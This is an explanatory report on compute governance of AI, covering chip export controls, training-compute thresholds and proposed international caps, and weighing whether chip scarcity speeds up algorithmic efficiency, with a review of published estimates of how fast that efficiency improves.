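# Compute scarcity, algorithmic efficiency and the governance of AI through computing power

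## Computing power as a means of governing AI

Compute governance is the use of control over chips and data centres to monitor, restrict or steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States already limits which chips Chinese companies may buy, and the European Union attaches legal duties to models that took a great deal of computing power to train. A common objection is that such control undermines itself, because developers who cannot get enough chips learn to do more with the ones they have, which makes chips matter less. People who make this objection often cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its models V3 and R1.

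The objection combines several claims, and each can be true while the others are false. Identifying them requires knowing what computing power does in AI and why governments chose it as the thing to control.

### Compute, training and inference

People in the field use "compute" to mean both the hardware that AI runs on and the quantity of calculation the hardware performs. That quantity is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the quantity of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

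In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its theoretical maximum at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At that rate it would perform 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, in about fourteen hours, and 10^26 in just under six days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

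Developers train a model by running a program that works through an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service gives so many answers that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites a 2021 estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Developers also use compute for experiments to find out which methods are worth using at full scale.

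Outsiders can notice a large training run more easily than inference, because it ties up thousands of chips that must work together. Running a single copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and anyone who obtains the weights can make more copies. This is why Sastry and colleagues think rules on the use of AI are not enough on their own, and why most proposals for compute governance focus on training.

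Compute became a target for policy because it roughly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's compute, data and size and its error on the task it was trained for. Developers have acted on these laws by using more compute. By the count Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The number of operations chips gave per dollar doubled only about every two years over the same period, and developers achieved the rest of the increase by buying more chips. Access to chips also affected how fast capabilities spread. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had either a lot of compute of their own or large grants from organisations that did.

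### Why chips are easier to govern than data or ideas

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues rate each of these, along with the trained model, on four properties that affect whether a government could control it.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be detected | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
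| Can be withheld | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can be counted | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, but the facts behind the compute column are fairly concrete. Colossus held 200,000 AI chips, which cost about $7 billion, and it needed some 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. A building that size is hard to overlook, but its use is harder to determine. Most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and an observer cannot tell from a satellite photograph which programs are running. An owner could also build a data centre underground, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

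Computing power can be withheld because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip decides who may use it, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Neither is true of an algorithm once its inventor has published it. The United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Computing power is also easy to quantify for much the same reason, since chips have measurable speeds and memory sizes. No comparable measure exists for the ability of a research team.

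The market is also very concentrated. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. In 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced under contract for other firms, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. These shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they could change. While they last, a government with influence over these few firms can affect the supply of AI chips almost everywhere.

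The algorithms column shows why the objection from scarcity deserves attention. A developer who finds a more efficient method replaces some computing power, which a state can see and withhold, with algorithms, which are mostly beyond its view and control.

### Four instruments

Export controls on chips are the most developed instrument. Sellers need a government licence to ship certain chips to certain countries or companies, and the government can refuse. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, closed that gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and their performance relative to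 size, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, along with more chipmaking tools and 140 more Chinese entities. In January 2026, however, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.

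Other rules cover the renting of computing power. Most AI developers do not own a data centre and instead rent capacity in someone else's over a network. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that BIS had long advised that a company renting out capacity exported nothing, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. A Chinese firm that could not buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The United States responded in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives such Chinese firms more than a set amount of capacity.

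A training-compute threshold places duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, without taking chips away from anyone. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one that is now in force. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Pistillo and colleagues regard a threshold as a filter that picks out models that merit a closer look, which then establishes whether they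 are dangerous. The filter relies on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the European nor the American scheme came with an independent technical means of checking a developer's figure.

International caps on compute remain proposals. States would agree on a maximum amount, for a single training run or more widely, and would need a way to check one another's compliance. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari surveys several schemes, including a "Global Compute Pause Button", in which tamper-proof counters inside the chips would stop a computation once it reached a preset number of operations. These counters do not yet exist in a form that a treaty could rely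 on. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need eighteen months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A cap would therefore have to stay meaningful through several years of progress in training methods before such hardware could be used to enforce it.

### The argument from scarcity

Put as carefully as possible, the objection has three premises:

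1. Scarcity makes developers find efficiency gains that they would not otherwise have found, or not so soon.
2. The gains are large enough to replace much of the missing compute.
3. Compute governance works only while dangerous capability needs large, visible amounts of compute.

Therefore scarcity weakens compute governance.

It is hard to test whether scarcity causes efficiency, because no one can observe what the same developers would have done with more compute. An efficient model from a developer under export controls does not prove the claim, since every developer has reasons to save compute. Compute is a large part of leading AI companies' costs, and Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even firms with budgets in the billions waited months or years for big orders of chips. A good study would compare similar developers with different supplies of chips, or follow the same developers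 before and after a control took effect. It would also establish when each method first appeared and whether well-supplied companies had already found it and kept it secret. Scarcity could even slow efficiency gains. It may give developers more reason to look for better methods, but it also leaves them less compute for testing ideas, some of which prove useful only at large scale.

Evidence on the size of efficiency gains has to be in the same units as the compute shortage. If a developer has one tenth of its rival's compute and finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, it can do what would previously have taken three tenths of the rival's supply. Most of the gap remains. If the rival adopts the method too, the ratio between them returns to ten to one, although both can now build better models than before. A headline figure for an efficiency gain is therefore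 not enough to show how far the gain offsets a shortage. One also needs to know how much of the gain came from scarcity, whether it holds up in the largest training runs and how quickly other developers copy it.

The least controversial of the three premises is that compute governance depends on large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, accept most of it. They write that control works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive and when using it requires a large data centre, and that technical progress is slowly eroding all three conditions. It is still unclear which capabilities are dangerous and how much compute each of them takes. The compute needed to match any fixed level of performance falls over time, while the compute needed for the most capable model of the day has kept rising. If danger begins at a fixed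 level of performance, more and more actors will reach it with too little compute for a government to notice, but if it lies mainly with the most capable models, governments will still have only a few very large and visible projects to watch. Some capabilities never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A harmful specialised model trained with that much compute would escape most of these instruments even without further gains in efficiency.

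Compute governance can depend on AI developers needing large, visible amounts of compute even if scarcity does not speed up the search for efficiency. Well-supplied companies improve their methods too, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Compute governance would then weaken over time whether or not the controls stayed in place, and the sensible response would be to revise thresholds and chip limits regularly. The controls have a hidden drawback for governments to weigh against their benefits only if scarcity itself produces efficiency gains. Even then, the drawback might be modest. If a control cuts a developer's compute by a factor of ten and prompts an extra twofold gain in efficiency, the developer still has only a fifth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had.

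### Scarcity for one side and scarcity for everyone

Export controls make compute scarce for some developers while others can still buy it. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected up to March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers and China had 15%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world total, and they record where the machines are located, which is not always where their users are. Still, Chinese developers have rivals with far more compute. They can read what these rivals publish and train their own models on the outputs of the rivals' models, a technique called distillation. Some of their apparent efficiency under export controls may therefore depend on work that rivals did with more compute.

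A fall in spending on AI would cause a different kind of shortage from export controls. If investors lost patience, the leading companies would also have to cut back on experiments and final training runs, and there would be fewer new and stronger models to copy from. Companies would keep the chips they had already bought but would be short of money for new hardware and electricity, and no government would have chosen who was affected. Researchers can study export controls by comparing developers on either side of the restriction, but to study a general downturn they would have to compare different periods, between which much else changes too. Success by Chinese developers under the controls would be little evidence of how fast the whole field would find better methods if everyone had less to spend.

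## What algorithmic efficiency is and how fast it improves

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance on unchanged hardware. Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, if an old training method needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new method needs 10^24, the new method has a gain of three.

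A developer can also adopt the new method and use as much compute as before. With 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it then gets a model that would have required 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. The larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. This figure depends on which old method is used for comparison. It also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs, which the definition does not guarantee. A method that gives a threefold gain at 10^24 FLOP could give a twofold gain at 10^20 and a tenfold gain at 10^26.

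### Savings that are not algorithmic

AI can get cheaper without any change in algorithmic efficiency. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) splits the saving into three parts. By 2024 chips gave about ten times as many operations per dollar. Karpathy's run also needed about a third as many operations, because it used better training text and passed over it fewer times. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two mainly to software that kept the chips busier. Only the threefold saving in operations counts as algorithmic efficiency. The split is rough, because OpenAI never reported how many times GPT-2 passed over its data, so the true number of operations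 used to train GPT-2 XL could be three times higher or lower.

Gains from better use of hardware are limited, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time, and they are easy to count twice. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone could call the repair a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but if they had already counted the new chips in full, they would be counting the same progress twice.

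A steep fall in the price of inference is weak evidence of how much compute someone would need to train a comparable model from scratch. A small model that answers as well as a large one costs less to run, but training it may have taken just as much compute. Competition can also push companies to lower prices by accepting smaller profits.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The same gain in efficiency helps large and small developers in different ways. For example, a small laboratory might have 10^24 FLOP available for a training run and a large one 10^26. If a capability takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, only the large laboratory can reach it. Suppose both then adopt a method that needs a third of the compute. The small laboratory can now reach that capability with its 10^24 FLOP. The large laboratory can use its 10^26 FLOP to achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^26 before, which lets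 it build a model that nobody could have built. Pilz, Heim and Brown call the first result the access effect and the second the performance effect.

In this example the large laboratory still has a hundred times the effective compute of the small one, but that ratio changes if the gain depends on the size of the run. Suppose the gain is only 1.5-fold at 3 × 10^24 FLOP but sixfold at the largest scale. The old capability then still takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the small laboratory has, while the large one has the equivalent of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. This makes the access effect smaller and the performance effect larger.

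The two effects also need different measurements. The access effect depends on catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. The performance effect depends on how fast the leading developers' own methods improve. Catch-up progress can be faster, because a follower knows the capability is attainable and can often train on the leader's outputs.

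### Estimates from models already released

Most estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves come from data on past models. Researchers collect release dates, test scores and training compute, and work out how fast the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. They often have to estimate the training compute because many developers do not publish it.

Later work usually starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data.

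Anson Ho, the first author, has since criticised the method. In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, he points out that in the model, efficiency depends only on the date. This implies that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, which he calls clearly false. He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. The data also stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers.

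A second difficulty is that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out. The best models soon score close to 100%, and results from different years no longer compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In their model, a system's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it scores 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed that

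capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models that were not products of distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. Capability therefore stays the same if the logarithm of compute falls by 0.297/0.168 each year, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about 6. When they followed the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not these were also the most capable, they got about 9 times a year.

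The weak point is k, which is based on twelve models. The first two LLaMA families give gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that better methods save the same fraction of compute at every scale, but they did not have the data to test this.

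The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training. For each capability level on a composite index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold per year. An average that gives more weight to the levels the author considered more reliable shows a fall of about 60-fold.

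Each line passes through only a handful of models, so a single odd pair can make it very steep. In its post, Epoch AI notes that one level in the MIRI data gives a rate of 30,000 times a year. It also compares GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken as a trend, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, xAI used a lot of compute for the result it got. MIRI's author does not take the 60-fold figure at face value either, and expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

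Ho's best guess in the newsletter is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy, but estimates by different methods all allow for gains of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Ho calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, which is consistent with the other estimates.

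### Estimates from prices and from a speed contest

*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and others at MIT, estimates gains in algorithmic efficiency from the prices customers pay to run models. The price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The paper then uses only open models, to reduce the influence of competition on prices, and divides out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining gain is about a factor of 3 each year.

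The inference figure matches the 2024 figure for pre-training by coincidence, since the first concerns running models and the second training them. Byrnes thinks the inference figure is about right and attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small ones, which then reach standards that used to require a large model. This reduces the compute needed to use AI, but it does not mean that a developer without a large model to distill from could train the small one with three times less compute each year.

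Gundlach's newer estimate uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which avoids relying on prices or comparing unlike models. Model size, data, hardware and target stay essentially the same, so a faster run has to come from better methods or software. The main contest allows about 124 million active parameters (weights) and eight Nvidia H100 chips. Gundlach finds that efficiency, measured in operations, improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Within the contest, which began in 2024, almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

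Allowing for better data and better use of it raises the yearly figure to about 2.2. Contestants can also find tricks that suit this one target and fail elsewhere, and one of the contest's founders has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to work at larger sizes. The estimates of operations are also rough, because Gundlach had AI models reconstruct them from the contest records. Even so, 1.6 is far below most of the figures from past models. A contest at a fixed small size cannot capture gains that appear only in larger runs, and some evidence suggests that these make up most of the historical total.

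### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions produced the progress that the 2024 study measured. That study's estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. If that gain came from a steady stream of better methods, removing those methods should make training thousands of times less efficient.

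They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error. The components included the optimiser, which decides how to adjust the weights, and the way a model represents the order of words. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older type of network to the modern one, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

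The authors then included estimates from other research for inventions they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, might contribute a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3 and better ways of splitting text into pieces a factor of 1.6. The total came to a factor of about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

These experiments used very little compute, around 10^15 FLOP. To see whether the missing gains appear in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of LSTMs with between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters and a series of Transformers with up to 29 million. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and nearly all large language models now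 use it.

In both cases the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of compute, but it fell faster for the Transformer, whose exponent was 0.093 against 0.067. The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. In the experiments the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. The estimate for the amounts of compute in use in 2017 is 77 times. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern one's, which suggests that those improvements save roughly the same fraction of compute at any size.

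The second gain that grows with scale came from correcting earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that size and text should grow together, a finding known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The older advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from the published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the older advice. For many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

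The paper then extrapolates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies efficiency by 352, the correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling by 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6. Together these give a gain of 3,360 times, allowing for rounding. Because the gains multiply, the paper measures each one's share by its logarithm. By this measure, the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone for 72%.

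The reconstruction's 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1 times a year. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, about 6.5 times as large. The authors suggest that better data, better text splitting, many small inventions or error in their own slopes could account for the difference. The yearly rates are closer than the usual comparison suggests, because a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year, less than the rounded figure of three.

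All of this depends on a long extrapolation from small experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and Epoch AI's post calls the step from there to the scale of real models heroic. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to tune Transformers than large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. An earlier extrapolation to about 10^23 FLOP gave more than 20,000-fold, a figure that still appears in discussions of the paper.

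The broader finding is more robust than the exact total, because the two changes provide most of the gain across the range of slopes the authors tried. Other research may strengthen it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models, whose gain Gundlach and colleagues had treated as a constant factor of 2. One paper estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

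Small users may therefore have gained far less than the headline rates suggest. In runs of about 10^16 FLOP, methods may have become only 20 times more efficient over the period, while hardware following Moore's law would have improved 32 times in ten years. For developers who kept enlarging their runs, methods became thousands of times more efficient. Using figures from the earlier extrapolation, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute grew at the historical rate, and about every 13 months for those who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

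Runs of that size are far too small to worry a government. But the same logic would apply to large developers if someone made another invention like the Transformer. If it improved the exponent as much as the Transformer did, a laboratory with a hundred times the compute of another would gain about six times as much from it. Such an invention can also look unremarkable in small tests, so a developer short of compute would find it harder to recognise.

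The measured gain in efficiency depends as much on the starting point as on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 compared with ordinary Transformers. A small developer trying to match a 2023 model today gets no help from the gain over LSTMs, because the 2023 model was already a Transformer. The developer benefits only from improvements made since then, including better data and distillation, which the MIT experiments largely left out.

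### Better data or better methods

Epoch AI's post tests whether the high estimates are plausible by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek's V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models are not very different in design. Gains that grow with scale explain some of this, but Epoch AI attributes most of the progress to better data. It notes that capabilities kept rising in the year before the post even though training compute had not grown much, which scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain.

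The post draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge objects to calling everything that compute does not explain "algorithmic progress". Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add a lot of synthetic text that other models write for training. Millidge does see signs of more progress in the methods themselves by 2025, including DeepSeek's more efficient way of handling long texts and a new optimiser called Muon.

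Byrnes reaches a similar view by adding up the known improvements. He estimates that better learning methods, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a recent program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than the original cost. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to better use of the hardware and 8 to better data. These four numbers are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Low estimates like his are compatible with a very large fall in cost, but other splits would fit as well.

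Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

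That is a gain of 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 times for methods. Changing both together gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. The separate gains could not simply be multiplied in the MIT ablations either. The statistical error on the joint rate is small, from 1.49 to 1.65, but Patel and Han warn that the result depends on which recipes and texts are chosen to represent each year. It also depends on the tests, and quite different data might do best on programming benchmarks.

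The advantage of better data could also shrink in larger runs, because large models have more capacity to absorb poor text. A developer that filters too strictly may also run out of text and have to train on the same pages many times, which works less well. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helps at low compute but that training on unfiltered data is best with enough compute. Data that a company buys from experts and keeps to itself helps only that company. But if the paper's finding holds generally, better public data mainly helps small developers and so strengthens the access effect, which is the opposite of what the Transformer did.

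Gundlach thinks the data explanation confuses better text with more text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over a small collection of text many times. Part of the later saving in compute came from going over a larger collection once, which OpenAI could have done in 2019 with text of the same quality. He estimates the gain from quality alone at 2 to 4 times over the period, though he finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. Present evidence suggests that data matters a good deal at small scale, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of the leading models. Whether the saving is credited to data or to algorithms is secondary for compute governance, as long as the saving is real and others can copy it.

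### Which rate answers which question

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Question | Source | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the compute needed to match an existing model fall, by any means? | MIRI | 16 to 60 measured, 20 expected | 2 to 200 |
| How fast do the methods and data of leading developers improve, with post-training? | Epoch AI | about 10 | 2 to 50 |
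| The same, mostly for pre-training and without distilled models | Ho and colleagues | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| How fast did pre-training improve from 2012 to 2023? | Ho and Besiroglu (2024) | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| How fast do methods improve for a small model on fixed data? | Gundlach | about 1.6 | none |
| How fast do public methods and data together improve small models? | Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
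| How fast does running a model of given quality become more efficient? | *The Price of Progress* | about 3 | none |

A government that wants to know how soon others will match today's best models needs the catch-up rate, which is the highest figure in the table and one of the least certain. The rates for small models are more precise, but they leave out distillation and most post-training and provide little evidence about large runs. They are the better guide to what a developer could achieve using public methods, without a stronger model to copy. None of the rates in the table shows how much of the progress happened because compute was scarce.

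The argument from scarcity depends heavily on which rate is used. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival's present models once methods have become ten times as efficient. That takes nearly five years if efficiency grows 1.6 times a year, about two years if it grows 3 times and about nine months if it grows 20 times. By then, a rival that has adopted the same improvements will have advanced too.

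## Whether scarcity speeds up or slows down efficiency research

Scarcity strengthens the incentive to save compute but leaves less of it for experiments. Economists have studied this kind of incentive in other industries since the 1930s. Losing experiments matters more in AI than in most of those industries, because AI researchers run their experiments on the same equipment that export controls restrict.

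### Induced innovation

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, people invent ways to use less of it. If wages rise faster than the price of machines, for example, inventors look for machines that replace workers. Economists call this induced innovation. Export controls make compute more expensive for Chinese developers, who have to use weaker chips or rent capacity abroad, so Hicks's hypothesis predicts that they will put more of their effort into saving compute. This is a prediction about the direction of their research and does not imply that they will discover more in total.

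Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, later built a formal theory of directed technical change, in which companies pursue the most profitable inventions. Scarcity makes each unit of an input more expensive, so saving one is worth more, but it also leaves fewer units to save, so the invention has a smaller market. In his model, which effect is stronger depends on how easily producers can replace one input with another. If replacement is hard, scarcity directs research towards getting more out of the scarce input. If it is easy, producers switch to the abundant input and research shifts towards that input too.

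Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips, another has 10,000, and a new method cuts the compute needed for any result by a fifth. The method frees 20,000 chips for the large developer and only 2,000 for the small one, but each freed chip is worth more to the small one. These two effects cancel exactly in the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to past models, in which capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Both developers get 25% more effective compute, which adds the same amount to their models' capability. By that formula, a shortage gives a developer no additional reason to look for this kind of saving.

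The usual objection to the argument from scarcity is that a laboratory with plenty of chips also wants efficient methods, because it can put every saving toward a more capable model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who credits improvements in algorithms, model design and data with at least as much of the progress between model generations as hardware and scale. Google is among the companies best supplied with chips, and Dean describes a constant search there for methods that get more out of each operation.

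A shortage can still change how a developer spends its money. A company that can buy chips freely chooses between buying another chip and hiring another researcher. If a government blocks the sale of those chips, the company can spend the same money only on researchers, data or worse chips. It may also have to work around the weaknesses of the hardware it can get, a problem its rivals do not have. Induced innovation is therefore more plausible for workarounds of this kind than for methods that every developer would want.

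### Firms that lost access to an input

The most careful measurement of how firms respond to export controls comes from a study of an earlier American rule. In 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they were bound for military use in China. The draft list covered 77 product categories, and BIS removed 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods from the 18 removed categories.

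Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers did not make up the loss. The affected firms then raised spending on research and development (R&D) by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patent applications. The increase covered unrelated technologies as well as the controlled ones. It appeared soon after the rule took effect and lasted until the data end in 2013.

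The evidence is stronger for a rise in patents than for a rise in R&D spending. When Liu and colleagues compared each affected firm with a closely matched one, the rise in patents remained but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. With a third method, which required a much smaller sample, most of the estimates were similar in size but few were significant. Liu and colleagues also found that patent applications in related fields by Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods rose by 361%, but from a very low starting point, so the increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier.

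The suppliers worked on replacements for the missing goods, which relieves a shortage but doesn't help anyone learn to use less. The equivalent in AI is a Chinese company that designs its own chips. Rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets and electronics, offer a closer parallel to algorithmic efficiency. China's 2010 cuts to its export quotas led to new sources of supply and to more innovation worldwide in the industries that depend on these metals, according to a study by Alfaro and co-authors that Liu and colleagues cite.

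The AI controls also differ from the 2007 rule in that losing access to chips leaves an AI developer with less equipment for research as well as for production. A manufacturer that can no longer import a component can usually still run its laboratory.

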